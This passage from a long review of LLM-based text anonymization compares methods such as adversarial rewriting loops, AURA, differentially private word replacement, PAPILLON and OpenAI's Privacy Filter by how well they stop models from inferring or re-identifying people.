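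But neither kind of reward helps with a clue that the frozen copy doesn't recognize. A copy with no knowledge of hook turns might not guess the city confidently, and the driver's original comment would then get the highest privacy score without any edits.

### Misleading the reader on purpose

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that adds clues pointing to a false value for a personal attribute. If the writer has a middle income, for example, it might add signs of a low one. An inference model then guesses the attribute, and the tool stops as soon as the guess is wrong. The tool doesn't need to remove the true clues, as long as the false ones outweigh them.

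Frikha and colleagues tested it on 525 artificial conversations, using Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, as both the rewriter and the reader. The reader's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, which looks much better than any result for SEAL or GRASP. When three other models did the rewriting, including a 70B Llama 3, Phi-3-small's accuracy fell only to between 13.5% and 15.4%. Phi-3-small may just be good at this kind of editing, but it is more likely that a model's edits work especially well against that same model.

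*Look Twice before You Leap* later ran IncogniText on an 8B Llama 3 and tested the output against DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has 685B parameters. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 12.3%. GPT-4o, used as a second reader, reached 14.1%. No other method that ran on a local model leaked less in this test. The false hints evidently misled models far larger than the one that wrote them, which counts against the idea that strong readers can always recover what a weaker model tries to hide.

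There are two reasons for caution. DeepSeek had helped the guardian by inventing the false personas in advance, although GPT-4o's similar score suggests that this made little difference. The readers also had standard instructions for guessing attributes and no particular reason to suspect planted clues. Some of Wen and Li's readers detected false details in the interviews, but a short comment gives a reader less to check such details against.

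The method also invented information in 65% of the rewritten conversations. Frikha and colleagues argue that writers want these inventions because they fool the attacker. That may be true of someone posting under a pseudonym, but a hospital can't add false symptoms to a patient's notes.

Frikha and colleagues also tested a rewriting program that offers differential privacy. With an ε of 2,500, it changed almost nothing, and Phi-3-small still inferred 62.5% of the attributes. With an ε of 1,000, accuracy fell to 27.8%, but utility fell to 39 out of 100, leaving little usable text. Even this ε is so far above the Census Bureau's 19.61 that the privacy guarantee is meaningless.

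### How the 8B model hid more than larger ones

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also ran adversarial anonymization with what they call frontier models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of these on ordinary comments, but after five rounds of its edits, GLM-5 still inferred 36.5% of the attributes. GRASP's best result was 19.5%. This is surprising, because a larger model should recognize more clues.

The "frontier" models are part of the explanation. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. The rest of the explanation is in the utility scores:

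| Texts | Editor | Rounds | GLM-5's accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 36.5% | 0.880 |
| Ordinary | GRASP | 1 | 31.9% or 37.8% | about 0.89 |
| Ordinary | GRASP | 4 | 19.5% | 0.683 |
| Harder | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 49.9% | 0.915 |
| Harder | GRASP | 1 | 52.1% | 0.906 |
| Harder | GRASP | 5 | 33.2% | 0.706 |

When GRASP keeps about as much utility as the larger models, it also leaks about as much. On the harder texts, three rounds of Gemini were slightly better than one round of GRASP on both utility and leakage. GRASP hides far more only when it keeps cutting, which also removes more of the meaning. On ordinary comments, GLM-5's score for preserved meaning was 0.755 after Claude's edits and 0.421 after four rounds of GRASP.

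The reward encourages this. If utility falls from 0.88 to 0.68, the model loses 0.02 points of reward, which it can recover by lowering the frozen copy's average confidence by about seven percentage points. Utility has little effect on the reward until it approaches the floor of 0.55.

One comment reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", and the guardian has to hide that the writer has a low income. Claude's final version is "housing costs take up a significant portion of my expenses these days", which still suggests that money is tight. GRASP produces "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live", which sounds natural and reveals nothing about the writer's income but is no longer about the writer's own life.

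Matching larger models at equal utility is still an achievement for an 8B model. Heavy cutting also helps a weak anonymizer, because deleting most of the details in a text will remove some revealing ones that the anonymizer didn't recognize, and no later reader can recover those from the text.

### A small model that doesn't know when to stop

Without special training, small models can edit even more clumsily. *Look Twice before You Leap*, first published in December 2025, ran plain adversarial anonymization for up to ten rounds with an 8B Llama 3 as both anonymizer and adversary. In one artificial comment, a data scientist in Dublin joked that their sitting room looked like NASA's control center. The edited version began "Ah, yes, the space I'm in now closely resembles a space".

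The study attributes this to what it calls *ghost leaks*. A small model keeps reporting clues that are not in the text or hardly matter. Each report triggers another edit, so the text keeps getting worse after privacy has stopped improving.

The remedy is to give the same small model a third role, the *arbitrator*. It checks each reported leak and rates it high, medium, low or invalid. In the test on artificial conversations, only high and medium ratings led to an edit, and the loop stopped when none remained. This is what happened with DeepSeek as the reader:

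| Editor | Arbitrator | DeepSeek's accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.4% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | no | 19.5% | 0.730 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | yes | 21.3% | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek (685B) | no | 20.6% | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek (685B) | yes | 20.9% | 0.924 |

The arbitrator saved much of the text that would otherwise have been lost, and leakage rose only slightly. A guardian about 85 times larger leaked almost the same amount but kept more of the text, presumably because it was better at identifying which details were revealing. This agrees with the Qwen results, which measured the balance between privacy and utility. A small guardian can apparently match a large one on privacy by removing text less selectively.

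These figures may understate the difference in leakage, because a guess about a job or a city counted only if its wording overlapped with the label. DeepSeek scored 44.4% on the unedited conversations, while the much smaller Phi-3-small scored 71.2% in Frikha and colleagues' test on what seem to be the same 525 texts. If the strict scoring missed many of DeepSeek's correct guesses, it may also have missed some that only a large guardian would have prevented.

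The arbitrator's judgment is only partly reassuring. Three annotators checked 200 of its decisions and found that it had allowed an edit for 95% of the leaks they considered real. But in a separate sample of leaks that it had rated low, which the system ignores, they considered 20% to be real. The annotators could also confirm only leaks they understood, so a clue that neither they nor the small model understood would not appear in either figure.

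*Look Twice before You Leap* also retested SEAL and measured a utility of only 0.464, compared with the 0.862 that Kim and colleagues measured after three rounds on their own data. *Look Twice* suggests that SEAL over-edits because its training doesn't include the arbitrator's rule for when to stop. Different texts, judges and numbers of rounds may explain some of the gap.

### The missing comparison

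These experiments show how much one or two large readers can infer from text that a small guardian has anonymized. Measuring how the leak grows with the reader's capability would require giving the same anonymized texts to a series of increasingly strong readers. Each reader would also have to read the unedited texts, to show how much it can infer without the guardian's edits.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether small models trained to hide attributes can hide them from larger readers. Staab and colleagues used five readers, but their guardian was GPT-4. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had three readers score the same GRASP outputs. After five rounds on the harder texts, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS inferred 23.0% of the attributes, Qwen3 29.3% and GLM-5 33.2%. A guardian that had checked with GPT-OSS would have underestimated GLM-5's inference rate by about ten percentage points.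 The paper doesn't report how well GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did on the unedited texts, so the three readers can't be ranked by ability.

Wen and Li came closest to the missing test when they compared twelve readers on text edited by their 7B model. But they measured how well the readers identified people through web search, and a reader's general capability may be a poor guide to that. In a similar test of three readers in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, the small GPT-5.4-mini identified more people than GPT-5.1 did.

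Combining the published scores into one series wouldn't work either, because the teams used different prompts and different rules for what counts as a correct answer. By those scores, GPT-4 is a better reader than GLM-5, and Phi-3-small is far better than DeepSeek, which is implausible.

The test would also need better texts. A language model wrote the 500 harder ones, so they mainly contain clues that a model of that generation could insert. The labels for the ordinary comments, like those for the Reddit profiles, record only what human readers inferred, so a model loses points when it is right and they were wrong. Real comments whose writers had confirmed the facts about themselves would avoid both problems.

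If the readers' accuracy leveled off near what they could achieve by guessing without the text, the small guardian would have hidden the attributes from every reader in the series. The guardian's own test would be little help in predicting the next reader's accuracy if accuracy kept rising across the series. The series should include at least one model released after the guardian was trained, since all the readers in these studies existed when the researchers chose their methods.

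## Deciding what to hide from a model that can search the web

The anonymizers in the previous section hide a fixed list of attributes, such as age, sex and occupation. A model that can search the web may not need any of these, because it can start from a research topic or an unusual piece of software and look for a matching page.

*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines the European Commission's measures for anonymizing the search data that Google must share with competitors. It argues that identifiers in free text "cannot be reduced to a predefined set of types". The researchers retrieved thousands of queries containing Eircodes, the Irish postcodes that each belong to a single address. Dozens of these Eircodes were each the starting point in several requests for directions, so the researchers could link the searches and infer where someone went and what interested them.

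Other details are harmless until a reader combines them. In an example from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks an accommodation provider about a cold fridge and the grams of carbohydrate in the food, and mentions a juice box by the bed. Together, these suggest diabetes. The benchmark contains 5,000 artificial messages with such groups of clues. Models small enough for a guardian to run locally missed most of the groups, and human reviewers rarely spotted them unaided.

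A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's own examples did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models without that training. But a language model invented the clues, so the small model may partly have learned patterns specific to that model. The benchmark also covers only eight attributes, and the sender specifies which of them to hide.

### Drawing up a list for each interview

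Tianshi Li, who identified six of the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews, later worked with Ziwen Li and Jianing Wen on a tool that extends the list for each text. They describe the tool, AURA, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. It works in four steps:

1. *Attack the original.* A search agent tries to identify the interviewee and reports which details matched the pages it found. A language model turns this evidence into broad categories, such as research area, software used or career stage. AURA adds them to the eight attributes that earlier anonymizers used.
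2. *Mask.* The usual loop of guessing and editing runs for up to five rounds with the longer list. AURA then compares the result with the original and puts a blank wherever the wording changed.
3. *Rebuild.* A model fills in the blanks in four different ways, guided by a summary of what makes the interview useful for research. The rest of the text stays as it was.
4. *Choose.* AURA rejects any version that is too specific about more than two of five topics: occupation, expertise, use of AI, region and stage of life. From the remaining versions, it picks the one that leaks least, and considers lost content only to break a tie. If all four are too specific, it takes the least specific one.

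For the topic of expertise, AURA's instructions give "15-year veteran chef who trained at Le Cordon Bleu" as too specific and "someone with work experience" as too vague.

AURA's agent searches the web only in the first step, because repeating the search after every edit would cost too much. The later checks use models that guess from the text alone, so AURA never tests whether a search could still find the person from the finished text.

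### Fifty-three identifiable interviews

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews. In each case, an earlier attack had led to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Three readers with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from the edited texts. An attempt counted as successful if the reader's suggested names included the right person.

To measure utility, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee, such as working in health research, with facts about how that person used AI. A pair survived if another model could still recover both facts from the edited text. The table shows how many of the 53 people each reader identified and what share of the pairs survived:

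| Editing method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names masked with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Earlier loop, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list per interview, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
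| AURA, eight attributes, Qwen 35B | 3 | 12 | 5 | 72.9% |
| AURA, list per interview, Qwen 35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones did. The detailed ones told the model to make minimal edits and preserve the speaker's meaning and tone, which probably left in many searchable details.

In the rows for GPT-4.1, the longer list accounts for most of the drop in identifications. Across the three readers, the earlier loop left 33 successful identifications out of 159 attempts. AURA with the same eight attributes kept more of the content by rebuilding the blanks, but still left 32. With a list for each interview, the number fell to 10. With only the categories from the search, and none of the eight standard attributes, it was 12. Age, sex and birthplace apparently mattered little once AURA was hiding the details that had led the agent to the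 person.

The standard list fails in one of the researchers' illustrative texts. The earlier loop hides a physicist's occupation by describing the job only as work in "a technical field", but it leaves in the phrase "dark matter signal", which is a much better search term than the job title. AURA's version uses "scientific signal" instead.

The longer list accounts for less of the improvement with the open Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters. The earlier loop with GPT-4.1 left 33 identifications. AURA with Qwen left 20 using the eight standard attributes and 11 using the longer list. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from changing the model and the editing method.

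The edits also made some interviews less accurate. Human judges found false information in about 13% of the rewritten passages they rated. In one example, a student nearing the end of a doctorate became someone who had "recently finished a research project".

### Who knew what to hide

Qwen did the editing, using lists that a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had compiled by searching the web. None of the three readers in the test had contributed to those lists, so AURA's protection wasn't limited to the model that had supplied the evidence.

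However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is itself a strong reader. It identified 90% of the people in Wen and Li's sample of 143 artificial interviews before any editing. Qwen didn't have to predict what a more capable reader would find, because DeepSeek had already shown it. A guardian could run DeepSeek on its own computers, but the searches would still send details from the unedited interview to a search service.

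The list also depends on what is online when the agent searches. If the matching paper is still under review, as it apparently was in one of Li's earlier cases, the search gives little evidence of what belongs on the list. All 53 interviews in the AURA test were traceable from the start, so the test can't measure how well the method protects people who become traceable later.

### How much the test can establish

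A model's size is evidently a poor guide to which reader to test. GPT-5.4-mini was the strongest reader, succeeding in 22.5% of its attempts across all the editing methods in the study, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.1 and 11.8% for Gemini-3-Flash. A guardian who masked names and tested the result with GPT-5.1 would have found 26 identifiable people and missed at least 14 of the 40 that GPT-5.4-mini could identify.

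A single reader can be enough if the guardian picks the right one. In Wen and Li's test with masked names, Kimi K3 found everyone that any of the other 11 configurations found, but the guardian would have had to test the others to know that.

With only 53 interviews, the identification rates are uncertain. For two identifications out of 53, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 13.0%. Gemini identified no one after AURA with GPT-4.1 was applied, but even that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.7%. The difference between 7 and 12 identifications by GPT-5.4-mini could easily be chance, although AURA with a list for each interview did better than the earlier loop against all three readers. No participant has confirmed any of the identities.

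To check whether the results were stable, the researchers had each reader repeat its attacks on 17 edited interviews, both on the same day and on another date. The first attacks were in April or May and the later ones in July. On the same day, the outcome changed for none of the 17 interviews with GPT-5.1, one with GPT-5.4-mini and two with Gemini. Between dates, it changed for one with GPT-5.1, one with GPT-5.4-mini and two with Gemini.

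The agreement between repeated attacks is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The repeated attacks used texts edited by AURA, where each reader had succeeded at most six times out of 53, and runs will nearly always agree when almost all of them fail. An attacker can also keep trying, so a person is still exposed even if the reader finds them in only one run out of several.

The researchers say their results support protection against the readers they tested "without establishing protection against arbitrary future models". They recommend testing against several readers before a release, telling participants about the remaining risk, and continuing to monitor especially revealing details.

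### Other people in the text

A guardian also has to decide whom to protect. An interview may mention a supervisor, and a court judgment may describe witnesses and relatives. AURA's test counts only identifications of the interviewee. The April 2026 study *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* instead checks what a reader can still infer about everyone in a text.

Its benchmark, SPIA, contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 artificial online texts. Together they describe 1,712 people. For each person, annotators recorded which of 15 kinds of information a reader could infer, from names and passport numbers to nationality and occupation. If a reader could infer $O_i$ facts about person $i$ from the original and can still infer $A_i$ after editing, the share of facts protected is

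$$1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}$$

Suppose a judgment reveals eight facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and editing hides six of the applicant's but neither of the witness's. The score is 60%, even though the witness has no protection. The study therefore also calculates the score for each person separately and averages the results, which gives 37.5% here.

In the judgments, a standard masking program hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers but protected only 33% of the facts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both editor and reader, adversarial anonymization protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of all facts in the judgments. The 36% includes the applicant's facts, so the rate for the other people must have been lower.

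The loop's focus on the applicant is a likely reason. When the researchers told the same model to redact listed kinds of information wherever they occurred, it protected 63% of the applicant's facts and 65% of everyone's. That version was also less useful, scoring 0.77 to the loop's 0.87.

On the online texts, the loop protected other people slightly better than the author. These texts are short and mostly about the author's own life, so an edit that hides something about the author often hides a relative too. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides both the author's marriage and Lisa's name.

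The scores give a passport number and a person's sex equal weight, so they don't measure how much harm the remaining facts could do. The judgments are also public, and the reader may have recognized some cases from its training, as seems to have happened with the court judgments that Maier and colleagues used. Such recognition would still be a leak, but it makes the judgments a harder test than private documents.

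### Replacing words at random

A guardian wouldn't need a list of revealing details or of people to protect if it could alter every word in a way that limits what any reader learns. Differentially private rewriting attempts this. *DP-MLM* (2024) describes a program that replaces words one at a time. A language model suggests words that would fit, and the program picks one partly at random. A limit ε applies to each word, so changing the original word can change the chance of any particular replacement by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

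The AURA researchers ran this program on the same 53 interviews:

| ε per word | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

With an ε of 10, nobody was identifiable, but no pair of facts was recoverable either. One rewritten passage begins "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". With an ε of 140, the text is mostly readable, but it is less useful than AURA's version with Qwen, and all three readers identified more people from it.

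Nobody was identifiable because the text had become gibberish, and the guarantee explains very little of this result. By the composition theorem, the limits for separate words add up, so *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) gives a text of ten words a total of 10ε. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, the interviewee speaks about 800 words on average. At the program's safest setting, an ε of 10 per word, the total for such an interview is about 8,000. This is far above even the Census Bureau's 17.14, so the setting guarantees practically nothing about the whole interview.

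A guardian could instead cap the total at 1, which would allow only 0.00125 for each of 800 words. The original word could then change the chance of any replacement by at most about 0.1%, so the program's choices would barely depend on the text.

Published methods often use an ε per word smaller than 10, but the totals are still large. The Yelp reviews used in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) average 209 words, so an ε of 3 per word adds up to about 625. Many of these methods also weaken the limit for words with very different meanings, so they make it hard to tell which of two similar words the writer used but may still reveal the general subject.

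### Recovering the original words

Even the protection for single words can be weak. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best way to guess an original word from its replacement. Let $y$ be the replacement, $c$ the altered words around it and $x$ a possible original. The attacker chooses the $x$ that maximizes

$$\Pr(y \mid x)\,\Pr(x)\,\Pr(c \mid x, y)$$

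The first factor is the chance that the program would replace $x$ with $y$, which the attacker knows if the program is public. The second is how common $x$ is, and the third is how well $x$ fits the altered context. Tong and colleagues estimated the second and third from 1,000 similar sentences, using a small BERT model for the context.

The attack was tested on sentences from film reviews in which a program called CusText+ had replaced the sensitive words. With an ε of 4 per word, it recovered about 50% of the original words when it used the context and 47% when it didn't. This doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because an ε of 4 allows a replacement to multiply the odds that a guess is right by up to 55, which is enough to raise its probability from 2% to 53%.

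If a reader ignores context, the guardian can calculate exactly the highest success rate it could reach, however capable the reader is. For readers that use context, Tong and colleagues could only estimate the maximum, at about 52.5%, and they leave the exact limit open. Their estimate relies on BERT, so a model that understands context better might recover more.

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested larger models on Yelp reviews by ten authors, which they had altered with SanText, another word-replacement program. A classifier identified the author of an original review 95% of the time. When the reviews were altered with an average ε of 1 per word, it was still right 83% of the time if the attacker had trained it on reviews altered in the same way. The researchers then prompted GPT-4o-mini to restore the reviews, giving it the altered text and a few examples. Its versions were closer in meaning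 to the originals, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 69%, presumably because the model had replaced the reviewers' style with its own.

The researchers suggest that a guardian could use this side effect by having a model clean up the altered text before release. By the post-processing theorem, the cleanup can't weaken the formal limit if the model never sees the original. But the restored text may reveal more of what the writer meant.

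Because the formal limits for whole texts are so loose, *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the privacy of rewriting programs directly. The method tests how easily an attacker can tell which original a rewritten text came from, judging by both wording and meaning. A guardian can then compare programs more fairly than by their ε alone. But a better reader might distinguish texts that the chosen tests cannot.

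## A local model that screens what is sent to a stronger cloud model

People who ask a chatbot to polish a job application usually paste in the whole letter, so the company that runs the chatbot receives their name, address and employment history. A small model on their own computer could do the work without sending anything, but often not as well. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the small model asks a more capable cloud model for help and tries to leave private information out of the request.

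The local model relies on the cloud model for an answer. If it removes too much from a message, it immediately gets a bad answer back, whereas a hospital that removes too much from its notes makes them less useful to researchers. The local model also has only seconds to screen each message, so it can't search the web for revealing details first, as AURA does.

### Asking for help without the details

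In PAPILLON, the local model rewrites the user's request, the cloud model answers the rewritten version, and the local model writes the final reply from that answer and the original request. In one example, a user wants a formal email about a job at a named company in a named Indian city. The cloud model receives only a request for an email to the human resources department of some company, and the local model can add the company's name afterwards.

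The researchers tested this on 237 real requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They defined leakage as the share of listed private details that still appeared in the rewritten request. A language model judged whether each final reply was at least as good as the one ChatGPT had originally given:

| Who answers | At least as good as the original reply | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
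| GPT-4o-mini, private details deleted | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) alone | 81.5% | nothing sent |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| PAPILLON with Mistral Small (22B) | 85.3% | 27.4% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.2 (1B) | 58.0% | 39.3% |

PAPILLON gave better replies than plain deletion did, but it improved on the local Llama alone by only four percentage points, or about nine requests. That gain is uncertain, because human raters agreed with the judge only about two thirds of the time. The quality of PAPILLON's replies also seems to have depended largely on the local model. When Li and colleagues tried four cloud models, those models scored 64% to 91% on their own, but PAPILLON scored 84% to 87% with them.

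A larger local model didn't necessarily leak less. Mistral Small has almost three times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 (8B) but leaked more than three times as much. It hid people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names, and it hid details less reliably when they were in a text that the user only wanted translated.

The leakage figures cover only details that users had stated outright. GPT-4o-mini made the list of private details by redacting the requests, so deleting those details gives 0% leakage by definition, and any detail it missed can't count as a leak. Nobody tested what the cloud model could infer from the rewritten requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are also private but harder to extract.

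Newer tools mostly replace details and leave the rest of the message alone. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) describe a local tool that finds personal details in German emails and names in legal texts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of details found with the share of flagged text that is correct, is about 0.95. They also masked names, dates and places in human rights cases and had classifiers predict whether the court had found a violation. The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original texts and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the masked ones. Masking evidently did little harm to performance on this task, but the study didn't test whether a reader could infer the masked details.

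*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) presents a tool that replaces each detail with an invented one of the same kind, such as another name, and puts the originals back into the cloud model's answer. In a test with 1,124 artificial messages, no listed detail reached the cloud word for word. This narrow measure doesn't count a partly replaced name as a leak, and the tool's detectors failed to match 1.3% of people's names exactly, presumably because they caught only part of each. The cloud model also still learns roughly where a user is when they ask which pharmacies are open near their address. The tool changes the house number by two to eight but keeps the street, because a false street would make the answer useless.

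### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that marks personal details so that other software can mask them. According to OpenAI's model card (2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. It marks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is meant to mark these only when they concern a private person, and to leave public information unmarked.

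On a standard benchmark of artificial texts, Privacy Filter found 98.0% of the text labeled as personal, and 94.0% of what it flagged was labeled. OpenAI then had GPT-5.4 look for personal details that the benchmark's labels had missed. With those excluded, 96.8% of the flagged text was correctly flagged.

The filter did much worse on a dataset of artificial medical consultations and legal questions, where it found 79.5% of the labeled text and only 41.4% of the text it flagged was labeled. The second figure is low partly because only details about the person asking are labeled, while the filter also flags details about other people. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training texts, both figures rose to about 96%.

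Privacy Filter relies heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no such phrase.

The filter struggles more when the clue is far away. In another test, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI reports that the filter finds fewer such numbers the further they are from the announcement, and suggests that its training included too few examples like this. The filter's design also limits the distance at which a clue can affect a label. It processes text in eight layers, and in each layer a token (a word or part of a word) can draw on the 128 tokens on either side, so the limit is $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ tokens, although the filter accepts texts of 128,000 tokens.

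OpenAI's announcement of the filter says that it "is not an anonymization tool", and OpenAI recommends human review for medical, legal and financial texts. The model card warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and unfamiliar kinds of password, and that users can't change what it looks for without retraining it.

### Why identifiers are easier to find than inferences

Whether a string is a phone number doesn't depend on who reads it, so developers can insert invented numbers into texts, as OpenAI did, and know exactly what the filter should find. A small model can learn this kind of task well from enough examples, and it usually needs only the surrounding sentence to identify a number.

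In Jathanna's example of what this approach misses, a user writes "I am the only radiologist at" a particular regional hospital and then describes a patient with a rare condition. Masking the hospital's name would help, but the other details may still identify it. To judge the risk, the guardian would have to know how many hospitals have a single radiologist and whether the reader could find out which ones they are. The risk may change when a hospital puts its staff list online, so developers can't give the sentence a permanent label. Similarly, in the example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the names, phone number and launch date in a business email, but the email still reveals that the company is about to launch a product.

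### Measuring who remains identifiable

Counting missed details is a poor way to measure how exposed someone is, because a birth date narrows down who they could be far more than their sex does. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, February 2026) therefore estimates how likely a reader is to pick the right person out of the whole US population.

The researchers took the characteristics of 100 people from US census survey records, choosing five for each person, such as state, birth date and occupation. They kept only people whom the five characteristics would almost certainly single out, so the results are higher than they would be for an average person. GPT-4.1 then wrote artificial medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts that contained these details. One version stated the details in standard form, along with an invented direct identifier such as a phone number.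 Another disguised the details with slang or odd formatting, and a third only implied the five characteristics.

After each tool had edited the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or if the characteristics it recovered gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. These are the rates for some of the tools:

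| Anonymizer | Standard form | Disguised | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), one pass | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Adversarial loop, all 15 kinds of detail listed | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Adversarial loop, 5 of the 15 listed | 44% | 64% | 22% |

When personal details were written in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect ones. Many conventional tools, including Presidio, missed disguised phone numbers and addresses. Azure did well partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. It also normally runs on Microsoft's servers, so it can't serve as a local screen.

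The last two rows of the table show results for Staab and colleagues' method, with GPT-4.1 both guessing and editing. The method was by far the best at hiding plainly stated details when it had the complete list of what to hide. When the list included only five of the 15 kinds of detail, it did worse than a single pass by the same model with general instructions. A local model that screens everyday messages won't have a complete list, because nobody can know in advance what users will write about.

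The column for implied details is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 could re-identify only 32% of people even from the unedited texts, so a low rate may reflect the reader's limits more than the tool's success. Krčo and colleagues tried newer models as readers, but GPT-5, for example, often refused to guess. Small differences also mean little with 100 texts. The rate rose from 32% to 37% after one tool masked the texts, though masking shouldn't make anyone easier to identify.

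Language matters too. On 50 texts in standard form, Presidio's rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish, whereas GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

### A refusal that reveals the answer

Even a local model that finds every private detail can leak information through its choice of what to withhold. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies this problem in databases that refuse risky questions.

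Suppose a database holds the salaries $a$, $b$ and $c$ of three colleagues, in thousands of dollars. It refuses to answer a question if the true answer, combined with its earlier answers, would reveal anyone's exact salary. A reader asks for the total, and the database answers 150. The reader then asks for the highest salary, $M$. Nobody earns more than $M$, so

$$150 = a + b + c \le 3M, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad M \ge 50$$

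If $M$ were 60, the other two salaries would add up to 90, and the reader couldn't tell which colleague earns 60. The database would answer, as it would for any other $M$ above 50. But if $M$ is exactly 50, all three colleagues must earn 50. The answer would reveal every salary, so the database refuses. A reader who knows the rule can work out that the database refuses only in this case, so the refusal reveals all three salaries.

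The remedy is for the database to ignore the true answer when deciding whether to respond. It uses only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, and refuses if any set of salaries that fits them would make the new answer revealing. The reader has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new, however capable the reader is. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that this property is provable. However, the database has to refuse more often. After giving a total of 150 for three salaries, it must refuse to give the highest, because all three could be 50 and the answer would then reveal every salary. It must refuse even if the colleagues actually earn 20, 50 and 80.

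Cohen's table of four people leaked in the same way, because the software blanked out only what the data required. The remedy is hard to apply to a text filter, which has to read a message to know what to mask. Each placeholder then shows where something private was and usually what kind of thing it was. Privacy Filter aims to leave public figures' names in place, so a masked name also suggests that the person isn't a public figure.

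### Placeholders and realistic substitutes

SurrogateShield replaces personal details with invented ones, so the message doesn't show where details were removed. Jathanna tested whether this helps by asking Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, to recover 196 personal details from 100 artificial messages. Jathanna told the model that a tool had replaced the details and what kinds of detail they were. Haiku recovered three when Presidio had replaced them with placeholders, and none when SurrogateShield had replaced them with invented ones. The three were one of the 53 names of people and two of the 17 place names.

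Jathanna suggests that the placeholders directed Haiku to the gaps. That is plausible, but three recoveries are too few to establish it. If both methods leaked equally, all three would come from the placeholder versions one time in eight. Zero recoveries out of 196 is also consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9%. Jathanna's Presidio setup doesn't check for street addresses or postcodes, so a leftover postcode may have given away a city.

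The choice of reader is a bigger problem. Jathanna argues that a stronger model would do no better, because the tool picks each substitute at random, so the substitute contains no information about the original. This is true, but the clues to a hidden city are usually in the words around it, and SurrogateShield leaves most of those in place. A reader who suspects that the names are false can ignore them and use the rest of the text, which is why false names looked safer than they were in Maier and colleagues' test on court judgments. Jathanna also tested the larger Claude Sonnet, which recovered nothing either, but on only 20 messages.

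Jathanna concedes that context can sometimes reveal a replaced detail. Substitutes are still clearly better than placeholders for a user who wants a useful answer. On an automatic measure of how similar in meaning the altered messages were to the originals, messages with substitutes scored 94.9% and messages with placeholders scored 81.6%.

### How far behind a local guardian is

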